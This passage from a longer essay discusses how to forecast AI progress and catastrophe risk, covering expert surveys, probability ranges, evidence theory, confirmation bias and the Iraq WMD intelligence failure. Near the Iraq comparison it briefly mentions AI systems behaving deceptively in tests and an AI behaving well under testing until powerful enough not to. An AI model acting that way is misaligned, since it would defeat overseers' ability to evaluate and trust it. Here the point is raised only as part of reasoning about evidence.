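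Combining the answers can't remove an error that everyone shares. If all five people overestimate small risks, any average of their answers will too. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that combining forecasts of extinction makes them more accurate. Using medians improved accuracy in the tournament overall, but that doesn't refute their argument, because the gain comes from questions on which people's mistakes could differ and someone could check the answers.

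### Who ends up giving an opinion

The combined figure also depends on who takes part. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then spend their time with others who share that belief. They consider AI safety researchers a particularly closed group, where giving a high estimate of doom can show commitment. About 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasting attracts worried people as well, which would make even the superforecasters' estimate too high.

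This selection can be strong. Suppose 10 percent of the people who look into AI risk become worried, and the worried ones are nine times as likely as the others to take a job in AI safety. Half of the people in the field will then be worried. An outsider might conclude that the evidence convinces half of the people who study it, when it convinced only one in ten. But this is a reason to give the specialists' worry less weight only if the people who didn't join the field studied the question as carefully as those who did, and the specialists may know more.

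The superforecasters were also selected. They earned their reputation on questions that looked no more than two years ahead. Most things change little in that time, so someone who assumes that the world changes slowly will do well on those questions, as the no-change formula did in the tournament. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration started from the same assumption. Their good records support it for ordinary short-term questions, but the two sides disagree about whether it holds for AI.

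The most accurate forecasters may not always be sceptical of AI risk. A commenter on FRI's announcement noted that several strong performers in Astral Codex Ten's yearly contest, including the forecasting group Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that people more easily notice examples that support their own view.

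Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. This suggests that part of the disagreement comes from something more general than views about AI. The source could be temperament or a reasonable belief that affects every danger, such as a low opinion of how governments handle emergencies.

Some people never give a number. At a conference in June 2026, Tetlock said that prominent experts have little reason to make explicit forecasts, because they can at best tie with others and will lose status if they are wrong (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). Surveys therefore leave out some of the people whose opinions readers most want.

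### The expert panel in 2026

FRI now also runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters to forecast the coming years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a reader who knew which expert to trust would still face a lot of uncertainty.

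The panel's short-range forecasts about AI have repeatedly been too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that the median expert appears to be substantially underestimating progress on such tests. A reader commented on that post that the section had 15 problems at the time, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that the four best earlier models had solved three between them. The forecast was still far too low, but the error amounted to only a few problems.

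The same thing happened with time horizons. In a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the median expert expected the best 80 percent time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. More than four-fifths of the expected rise had therefore appeared on the chart less than three weeks after the survey opened.

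Superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that since the previous summer, both groups had raised their forecasts of how much impact AI will have by 2040, the superforecasters by about twice as much. The superforecasters' median year for AI to succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take people eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Assuming most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, the superforecasters expected this to happen in 2047 and the experts in 2050. It now matters much less which group a reader trusts on how fast AI will advance.

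She has good reason to expect faster progress on tests than the panel forecasts, since the panel has underestimated it several times. But she shouldn't simply make the panel's AGI date earlier by the same proportion. A forecaster can underestimate test scores and still be right that high scores will take a long time to change most jobs, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

She also has to check what the panel was asked. In its first published results, FRI gave a 23 percent probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the question had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress, and FRI corrected the wording of its report. An answer of 23 percent could come from someone who is certain that about a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid", or from someone who sees a 23 percent chance that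 everyone will. Only the second person's answer can be used as the odds of rapid progress.

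## Should the answer be a single number?

Even when a question is clear, a forecast may not show how much its author knows. Two experts might both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent, one after years of study and the other because he has very little evidence and 25 sounds cautious. Philosophers and statisticians have long disagreed about whether someone with so little evidence should give a single number.

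### What a number is good for

The usual alternative to a number is a phrase, but people read phrases differently. Heuer, who devised the analysis of competing hypotheses, reports that when 23 NATO officers put percentages on phrases such as "highly unlikely", their answers for the same phrase often differed widely. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) write in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* that how bad the outcome would be may also affect how people read such words. (The IPCC is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science.) The word "possible" in the joint statement in Asterisk may have hidden disagreements in the same way.

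By giving a number, a forecaster also commits himself to a definite claim. If people can check whether the event happened, they can score him and compare him with other forecasters. Numbers are useful in decisions too. A 25 percent chance of losing $100 million is an expected loss of $25 million, which a company can compare with the price of a precaution. A forecaster also needs numbers to calculate the odds between scenarios, which he can then multiply by a likelihood ratio when new evidence arrives.

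### How much evidence stands behind it

The economist John Maynard Keynes pointed out in 1921 that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but either way the probability then rests on more evidence. He called the amount of relevant evidence its weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) contrasts weight with the balance of the evidence, which is how far it favours one answer over another.

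A man has seen a coin land heads 50 times in 100 tosses. A woman has a different coin, which may be biased, and has never seen anyone toss it. Both put the chance of heads at 50 percent. By Laplace's rule of succession, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(heads + 1) / (tosses + 2).

One more head moves the man's estimate from 51/102 to 52/103, or from 50 percent to about 50.5 percent. It moves the woman's from 1/2 to 2/3, or from 50 percent to about 67 percent. Defenders of single numbers say that this difference answers Keynes's concern, because the weight of the evidence is reflected in how little the number changes when new evidence arrives. A forecaster can report that weight by saying how far a given observation would move her estimate. The concerned participant in FRI's example did this when he said that one crux would cut his estimate from 25 percent to 6.2 percent.

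This is useful, but it doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the man's coin. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to one on "red or yellow", which suggests they think blue is more likely. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Both preferred bets have a known chance of winning. Some economists think the pattern is a habit from real life, where whoever offers a bet may know more than we do, so it doesn't prove that reasonable people need something other than single numbers.

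Evidence can also be evenly balanced when there is plenty of it. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the problem is that their evidence conflicts, and a third witness may help more than a hundred further statements from the first two. The data on AI adoption are a little like this, because they are plentiful and each side cites them.

### Belief and Plausibility

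Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes separate figures for the evidence that a catastrophe will happen and the evidence that it won't. ("P(doom)" is a nickname for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe.) He illustrates this with a six-sided die. A player has seen three faces, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. She might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, because one of the three faces she has seen has one. The figure for how sure she can be of a star is 1/6, because only one of the six faces certainly has one. The figure for whether a star could come up is 4/6, because as many as four faces might have one.

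In evidence theory, the mathematics Lohn uses, the 1/6 is the Belief in a star and the 4/6 is its Plausibility. He writes an expert's view of catastrophe as a triplet, [C, N, I], where C is certainty that it will happen, N is certainty that it won't and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N. To get back to a probability, Lohn ignores I and uses

p = C / (C + N).

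For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] and p is 1/3.

The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give a probability of 25 percent. An expert who gives the first thinks she knows all she needs to, and her Plausibility is only 0.25. Another who gives the second knows almost nothing, so his Plausibility is 0.997. A government would want to know which kind of expert was advising it, and the probability alone doesn't show this.

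Lohn applies this to FRI's adversarial collaboration, in which the sceptics gave about 0.1 percent and the concerned group 25 percent. Mathematically, the two groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe. If the sceptics' triplet was [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's was [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], they disagreed only about the case against catastrophe and how much is unknown. Lohn doesn't claim this happened. The concerned group had arguments for catastrophe that the sceptics found weak, so their Beliefs in it probably differed too. Nobody can tell by how much, because FRI asked only for probabilities.

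Lohn's formula for p assumes that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportions as the evidence at hand, which is a lot to assume for an expert who has four-thousandths of the total. It gives 25 percent to both the expert with [0.25, 0.75, 0] and the one with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Someone could just as reasonably split the missing evidence equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, which would leave the first expert at 25 percent but move the second to 49.9.

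#### When two experts disagree

Expert A says she is 15 percent confident in a catastrophe, and expert B says 20. Before anyone can combine their views, they have to say what the remaining 85 and 80 percent mean. If both assign all of the remainder to no catastrophe and leave nothing uncommitted, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Their agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and their agreement on no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. Their conflict is the sum of the other two products, 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

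Yager's rule moves the conflict into ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Lohn also works through a case where the remaining 85 and 80 percent are pure ignorance, and another where both experts are certain but an analyst considers them only 30 percent reliable and counts the other 70 percent as ignorance.

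| Meaning of the remaining 85 and 80 percent | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty, from experts who are 30 percent reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty, from experts who are 30 percent reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

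The combined Belief ranges from 0.03 to 0.32, even though the experts gave the same figures, 15 and 20 percent, in every case. The result depends far more on what they meant by the remaining 85 and 80 percent than on the choice of combination rule.

The choice of rule matters most when experts contradict each other, as in a notorious example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In an AI version, one expert is 99 percent sure that any catastrophe will come from misuse, and another is 99 percent sure that it will come from a single superintelligent system. Both give the remaining 1 percent to gradual disempowerment. Dempster's rule gives gradual disempowerment a Belief of 100 percent, because it is the only scenario that neither expert has ruled out. Yager's rule gives it 0.01 percent and counts the remaining 99.99 percent as ignorance.

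The absurd result arises largely because each expert gave the other's favourite scenario no chance. If an analyst treats both experts as 90 percent reliable, Dempster's rule gives misuse and superintelligence about 47 percent each and gradual disempowerment about 1 percent. This small allowance for error removes the absurdity, but an analyst who leaves it out can get a ranking that both experts would reject.

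Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent. When two experts have read the same papers, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average. It combines the triplets from the two experts who are 30 percent reliable into [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], with a Belief between their individual figures. Lohn admits that the variety of methods and their sometimes strange results are an important shortcoming, and that experts' triplets are guesses, just like their probabilities. His practical advice, which doesn't depend on the combination rules, is that policymakers should keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong it is that it won't.

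### Using a range

Imprecise probability keeps the ordinary rules of probability but does not require a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a person's beliefs under this approach to a committee whose members each have a precise probability for everything. The person holds only the opinions that all the members share. When evidence arrives, each member updates separately.

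The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2005 that ranges are "the proper response to unspecific evidence", and not just a concession to people's limited powers of calculation. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, quotes this defence and argues against it, but also gives a good example in its favour. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you have to judge how likely it is that the next object will be toothpaste. There is no theory of such bags and no record of similar ones, and better reasoning wouldn't help. Scarce evidence alone doesn't make it hard to choose a single number. We know almost nothing about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but 50 percent is clearly about right.

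A forecaster who treats all possibilities as equally likely still can't justify a single number, because her answer depends on how she describes the possibilities. For example, she may know only that AI will make research between one and four times as fast. If she spreads her probability evenly over those speeds, the chance that research will be more than twice as fast is 2/3. If she spreads it evenly over the time a project will take, which is between a quarter of the original time and all of it, the chance of the same event is 1/3. A range from 1/3 to 2/3 at least shows that she has no reason to prefer either description.

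An average can hide this kind of choice. In *[Draft] The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox*, a journalist presses a cosmologist for the chance that our world is a computer simulation whose makers will switch it off. The cosmologist has no idea, so he spreads his probability evenly over 100 orders of magnitude, from one in 10¹⁰⁰ up to certainty, with 1 percent on each. The journalist works out the average and prints the headline "1 in 230", which doesn't reveal this assumption. A reader replied that the assumption was at fault, and that is right, because the average depends almost entirely on the lowest chance the cosmologist considered. If he had gone down only to one in ten billion, the average would have been 1 in 23.

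#### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection is that someone with a range can turn down free money. A woman's probability of rain tomorrow is 10 to 80 percent. She knows that she will be offered two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A: she loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: she wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

If p is the probability of rain, bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average, so it is attractive when p is below 60 percent. Bet B is worth 25p − 10 dollars, so it is attractive when p is above 40 percent. Anyone who gives rain a single probability will want at least one of the bets. The woman's range extends below 40 percent and above 60 percent, so it seems she may refuse bet A and then bet B. Yet accepting both would have made her $5 whatever the weather.

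She could avoid this by betting as if her probability were the midpoint, 45 percent. She would then pay up to exactly $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, and Elga asks why she needs a range if her evidence supports such a precise price. She could instead narrow her range to 60 to 80 percent after refusing bet A, which would make her accept bet B. Elga answers that refusing a bet gives her no evidence about the weather. Or she could plan to accept bet B if she refuses bet A. Elga thinks this fails too, because she cares only about money, and bet B has the same possible payoffs whether or not anyone offered her bet A.

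Isaac Levi, one of the first philosophers to defend ranges, had accepted in a similar case that refusing both bets can be rational. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that someone with a range can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* also disputes Elga's principle about sequences. *Credal Dilemmas* (2014) instead treats our intuitions about such cases as evidence that people do have imprecise beliefs.

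Elga's argument is strong against anyone who judges each bet alone. It is weaker against someone who knows that both bets are coming, because she can see that taking both beats taking neither and rule out taking neither from the start. The argument is also about betting, and a forecaster who reports that her evidence fits anything from 10 to 80 percent has described her evidence correctly, even if she needs a further rule before she can act on it.

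Ranges are also hard to score well, a drawback that matters more for forecasting. A good scoring rule for single numbers is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster expects her best score only if she reports what she really thinks. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) uses a theorem that no such rule exists for imprecise probabilities. In the extreme case, a forecaster who always answers "0 to 100 percent" is never wrong but tells us nothing useful. A group can avoid this problem if each member records a single number for later scoring and the group publishes the spread.

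### Ranking scenarios when the ranges overlap

A ranking can hold even when the probabilities behind it are very imprecise. Suppose a friend joins the woman and her brother from the earlier examples, and gives gradual diffusion 15 percent and rapid acceleration 12 percent. If the evidence doesn't rule out any of the three people's probabilities, all of them are admissible.

| Forecaster | Gradual diffusion | Rapid acceleration | Neither | Odds for gradual diffusion |
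|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 60% | 20% | 20% | 3 to 1 |
| Her brother | 6% | 2% | 92% | 3 to 1 |
| Their friend | 15% | 12% | 73% | 1.25 to 1 |

Estimates range from 6 to 60 percent for gradual diffusion and from 2 to 20 percent for rapid acceleration. The ranges overlap a lot, but gradual diffusion is more likely in every row, so the three can rank it first without agreeing on how likely it is.

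Three other forecasters produce exactly the same ranges:

| Forecaster | Gradual diffusion | Rapid acceleration | Neither | Odds for gradual diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An economist | 60% | 2% | 38% | 30 to 1 |
| An engineer | 6% | 20% | 74% | 0.3 to 1 |
| A lawyer | 15% | 12% | 73% | 1.25 to 1 |

Here no ranking holds, because the engineer thinks rapid acceleration is more than three times as likely as gradual diffusion. The evidence hasn't ruled out either order, but that doesn't make the scenarios equally likely. A group should publish each member's pair of numbers, because both groups have the same ranges, 6 to 60 and 2 to 20. Ranges alone are enough to determine the order only when they don't overlap.

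Sometimes the scenarios' probabilities are connected in a way that settles their order, even if each one is a range. In the earlier example, gradual disempowerment had a probability of 30 percent and a misuse catastrophe 10 percent. If nobody knows how the two are related, the chance of both could be anything from 0 to 10 percent. The chance of disempowerment alone is then 20 to 30 percent, and of misuse alone 0 to 10 percent. We subtract the same overlap from both figures, so disempowerment alone is always 20 points more likely.

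A unanimous ranking is also fragile. The evidence of 2025 and 2026 was perhaps two or three times as likely under rapid acceleration as under gradual diffusion. If the odds in their table don't yet include this evidence, updating by a factor of 2 would leave the woman and her brother at 1.5 to 1 for gradual diffusion but move their friend to 1.6 to 1 for rapid acceleration, so the three would no longer agree on which scenario is more likely.

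One eccentric forecaster can block any ranking, and a group can get any ranking it wants by admitting only like-minded people. The group should therefore agree on who or what to admit, and why, before anyone looks at the odds. Elga argues that each rational person must have a precise probability, but not that everyone with the same evidence must have the same one, so someone who accepts his argument can still rank scenarios this way.

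### Reporting likelihood and confidence separately

For decades, climate scientists have had to tell governments both how likely an outcome is and how much they trust the finding. Under the guidance from Mastrandrea and colleagues, they use a separate scale for each.

The likelihood scale attaches words to probabilities. "Virtually certain" means 99 to 100 percent, "likely" 66 to 100, "about as likely as not" 33 to 66, "unlikely" 0 to 33, and "exceptionally unlikely" 0 to 1. The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, which should not be read as probabilities. To choose a confidence level, authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They must also write a traceable account of how they reached their judgement. They should normally give a likelihood only for high-confidence findings. When evidence is limited and agreement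 is low, they report only the evidence and agreement grades.

Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Applied to AI forecasting, this rule would eliminate many estimates of 50 percent. They also suggest that members of a group write down their own assessments before discussing them, since groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. When one finding depends on another, they advise authors to rate their confidence in each separately. For example, a forecaster might be less confident that AI will be able to do nearly all work than that people would lose influence if it could.

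*Confident, likely, or both?* reports that the IPCC hasn't updated the system since 2010, although critics say that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remain unclear. Even so, the system requires more information than AI forecasts usually provide, since they often give only a percentage.

For rapid acceleration against gradual diffusion, the IPCC's rules would probably allow only the grades for evidence and agreement. Leaving out the odds would be a mistake here, because readers need them to update when new evidence appears. The woman, her brother and their friend could report theirs as follows, if they put the evidence of 2025 and 2026 at a factor of 2 to 3:

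We compared two scenarios for the end of 2035. In rapid acceleration, companies are using AI systems that can replace top experts in nearly all work done at a computer. In gradual diffusion, no such systems are in use, although people spend more of their working hours with AI. We rank neither scenario first. Our odds range from 1.5 to 1 for gradual diffusion to 2.4 to 1 for rapid acceleration. We each wrote down our odds before discussing them, and we have published them. We have medium evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, limited evidence about how fast organisations will change in response, and low agreement among ourselves. We started with odds of between 1.25 and 3 to 1 for gradual diffusion, and we think the evidence of 2025 and 2026 was two to three times as likely under rapid acceleration. Before that evidence, we put the probability of a future that fits neither scenario at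 between 20 and 92 percent. We would all rank rapid acceleration first after an observation twice as likely under that scenario, and gradual diffusion first after an observation three times as likely under that one.

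## What goes wrong when people commit to one scenario too early?

The woman, her brother and their friend could decline to say which scenario was more likely, but a government writing a budget or a researcher choosing a project often has to pick one.

Some commitments to a scenario are harder to undo than others. Suppose a minister believes rapid acceleration has a 60 percent chance. She can easily change that belief next week. She then asks a team to draft an emergency plan that assumes AI research will speed up sharply by 2028, which the team can do without believing it will. Finally, she closes the office that studies how AI affects jobs, and its staff find work elsewhere. If she changes her mind a year later, she can drop the plan in an afternoon, but rebuilding the office might take years. Releasing a powerful model for anyone to download is even harder to undo, because nobody can recall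 the copies.

Planning around an unproven assumption does little harm as long as the planners remember that it is unproven. If they forget, they may base choices on it that are hard to reverse.

### How commitment changes the use of evidence

Even a trivial commitment can affect how people use later evidence. In *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2021) analysed an experiment in which ten people watched two short displays of moving dots and estimated the average direction. After the first display, they sometimes had to say which side of a line the dots were heading towards, and sometimes just pressed a button. Twenty other people did a similar task with two runs of eight numbers. In both groups, after stating a choice, people gave the first batch of evidence more weight in their final estimate and the second batch less. Those who discounted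 the later evidence most also tended to favour whatever part of it agreed with their choice.

Stating a choice changed which evidence counted toward people's final estimates, but on average those estimates were about as accurate as when they hadn't stated one. The samples were small, and nobody had a reputation or a salary at stake. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* reports that people's brains seem to register contrary evidence normally, and that the bias arises when they use it.

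In a well-known 1979 experiment on strongly held views, Lord, Ross and Lepper chose 48 Stanford students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they don't. The students rated how well each study was conducted on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters rated the study that agreed with them 3.1 points higher than the other, and opponents rated theirs 1.8 points higher. Both groups then said that the mixed evidence had strengthened their original views.

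Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment with 118 people and got very similar results, but they dispute the finding that mixed evidence made people more extreme. Lord and his colleagues had no comparison group and relied on the students' own reports of how their views had changed. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, people moved in the direction of the evidence, whatever they had believed before. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had found that mixed evidence sometimes makes people more extreme, but not often.

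Judging a study partly by its conclusion can be reasonable. A grown man whose bathroom scale reads 20 kilograms should doubt the scale. But people go wrong when they dismiss a study because it contradicts their belief, then become surer of the belief because no good study contradicts it.

People can also keep believing something after learning that the evidence for it was false. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave people two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make good firefighters or that they make bad ones. Some participants also wrote an explanation of why this might be so. When the researchers then told them that the cases were fictitious, participants tended to keep the belief, especially if they had explained it. Writing an AI scenario consists largely of explaining how something could happen, so it may make the writer's belief in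 that scenario harder to give up.

*Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* (Eriksson and Simpson, 2013) notes that people often still accept a finding after a clear demonstration that it is wrong, and shows that whether they do depends largely on how the journal and the original researchers respond. The AI Futures Project therefore did well to replace its own timelines model, though readers who never saw the new one may still believe the old dates.

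### The weapons that Iraq didn't have

In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, its intelligence agencies told the government that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They also said Iraq had biological weapons and mobile factories for making more, and probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no biological stockpiles or mobile factories, no substantial chemical stockpiles, and no sign that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, investigated the mistake. Its *Case Study*, published in March 2005, explains how it happened.

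The analysts had started from a reasonable guess, since Iraq had used chemical weapons, had hidden weapons programmes before, and had never accounted for stocks it once declared. In November 1990 the agencies had also thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, and after the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer than almost anyone expected. They were determined not to let Iraq fool them again, and over the years their guess, in the commission's words, "hardened into a presumption".

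The most important evidence for an Iraqi nuclear programme was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most of the agencies decided the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, largely because they could work in them. But the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Army rocket specialists had advised that rockets didn't need such precisely made tubes, but later admitted they hadn't known how precise the tubes in Iraq's rockets, or in comparable American ones, had to be.

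Nearly all the agencies' information about the mobile factories came from an informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Images from 2001 contradicted his story, but analysts attributed the contradiction to Iraqi deception.

Failing to find weapons in a country that is good at hiding things is only weak evidence that it has none, but it is never evidence that it has some. Suppose a search would find nothing 90 percent of the time if Iraq had hidden weapons, and every time if it had none. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 for weapons, so odds of 4 to 1 that Iraq has them fall to 3.6 to 1. After ten such searches, the odds would be about 1.4 to 1 if the searches were independent, and higher if the same hiding method could defeat all ten.

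The analysts also based new judgements on earlier ones without carrying over the earlier ones' uncertainty, which the commission calls "layering". One analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been starting to think Iraq didn't have much of a chemical weapons programme. After Curveball's reports about biological weapons, they went back to thinking it did, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind was probably hiding the other.

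Suppose an analyst is 70 percent sure that Iraq is making biological weapons. She thinks chemical weapons are 80 percent likely if it is and 30 percent likely if it isn't. Her probability of chemical weapons should be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 65 percent, but if she treats the biological weapons as settled, she will report 80 percent. She later learns that her source, Curveball, is unreliable, and her 70 percent falls to 20. The probability of chemical weapons should then fall to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 40 percent. A colleague who has only seen her report will keep using 80 percent, because she didn't mention biological weapons or Curveball in it.

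The agencies also claimed that Iraq had added much of its chemical stockpile in the past year. They based this mainly on satellite images of activity at ammunition depots, but that activity was probably routine. The United States had more than doubled its photography of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and the analysts didn't know how much it had increased. Much of the apparent increase in activity may have come from taking more pictures.

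In 12 years the agencies produced no analysis of whether Saddam Hussein might have destroyed his weapons, for example to escape sanctions. A senior intelligence officer said the idea would have been very difficult to publish, even as an exercise in arguing the other side. Several informants said that Iraq had no such weapons, but intelligence officers took this for disinformation. One informant explained that Iraq would never admit to having none, because doing so would be suicidal in the Middle East. The officers who gathered intelligence often worked from requests designed to confirm the prevailing view. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* describes the same tendency in people making simple choices in a laboratory.

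The WMD Commission admits that considering the alternative would probably not have led the analysts to the right answer. Iraq behaved as if it had something to hide, and Saddam's generals were surprised when he told them in late 2002 that there were no weapons. But a serious discussion would at least have warned the government of another possibility. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysis. However, it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, according to a passage quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*. A Senate committee had already blamed "groupthink" in 2004, as the Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found* (2005) recounts.

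The comparison with AI fails in several ways. A search of Iraq could settle whether it had the weapons, but whether AI will accelerate is not yet determined and depends partly on what people do. Iraq's government was also trying to deceive inspectors, while nobody is hiding the future of AI, although companies keep secrets and some AI systems have behaved deceptively in tests. Perhaps most importantly, AI's rival scenarios have well-known supporters who criticise each other in public, whereas hardly anyone in the agencies argued that Saddam had disarmed.

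People on each side of the AI debate have a ready explanation for missing evidence. Someone who fears a deceptive AI can say that it would behave well in tests until it was powerful enough not to. Someone who expects slow diffusion can say that an impressive new system proves nothing, because the effects come later. Both may be right, but good behaviour in tests should still make deception a little less likely, just as finding an empty warehouse in Iraq made it a little less likely that the country had the suspected weapons. Years of faster and faster progress should likewise make slow diffusion less likely.

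### What each commitment could cost

Narayanan and Kapoor think that committing to one scenario already makes it hard for the two sides to understand each other. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they discuss a reply from Scott Alexander, an *AI 2027* author, to their prediction that AI won't far outdo people at political forecasting. Alexander answered that evolution had no reason to make people as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor had meant people with modern tools and training, and after reading his reply several times they still couldn't tell where they disagreed with him. The two groups in FRI's adversarial collaboration avoided this kind of misunderstanding, but only with eight weeks of organised discussion.

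#### Rapid acceleration

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping powerful AI in very few hands would create dangers of its own. Policies that do this, such as licences, export controls and bans on open models, seem wise if superintelligence is close. But when many products depend on the same model, one flaw exposes all of them, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. Only the few companies that build such models would have the access that safety research needs. Some precautions would also give AI more power. For example, letting a chatbot read a user's search history helps it judge whether a request is malicious, but also gives it access to a lot of private information.

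*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, shows how the belief that AI is exceptional can become an argument for racing. It argues that, because AI is not normal, the West must keep control of it and must not slow its own defences while adversaries improve their means of attack. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that talk of a race with China has done much damage so far. They saw no rush to adopt AI carelessly, and US state legislators introduced 700 AI bills in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for the dangers of concentrated control is mostly historical comparison and reasoning.

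*AI 2027* can be defended on the grounds that it doesn't recommend racing, since humanity loses in the ending where the race continues. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge an advantage of concentration: governments can watch a handful of companies more easily than thousands. If *AI 2027* is right about the technology, making powerful models widely available could be the worse mistake.

Committing to rapid acceleration may also draw attention away from other harms. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on a May 2025 debate between Lifland and Kapoor, dkalish complains that the story of superintelligence sidelines job losses, inequality and algorithmic discrimination, all of which would remain if AI stopped improving tomorrow. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on an effective altruism forum, similarly complains that donors fund work on AI risk because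 of stories and improvised models, when they could support causes with better evidence behind them.

A commenter replied to the post that doing nothing about AI is also a decision, and that stronger evidence for one cause doesn't show that it does more good. Lifland and Kapoor agreed in their debate that governments should prepare for sudden job losses from AI, so belief in rapid acceleration doesn't have to crowd out such work. To tell whether it has, we would need to compare what funders spend with what they would have spent otherwise, and neither dkalish nor the post does this.

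#### Gradual diffusion

People who commit to gradual diffusion may run out of time to prepare. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts only that AI's effects may be gradual "at first". The International AI Safety Report, quoted in *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, warns that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk. dkalish adds that people who focus on diffusion within one economy may overlook international competition and spying on AI companies.

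Suppose a country needs three years to pass a safety law and to hire and train inspectors, and clear signs of acceleration appear 18 months before the danger. If it waits for the signs, it will be 18 months late. Nobody knows how long the warning would be, but it could be short. METR's estimate for Anthropic came only about a year after Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI was nowhere close to improving itself.

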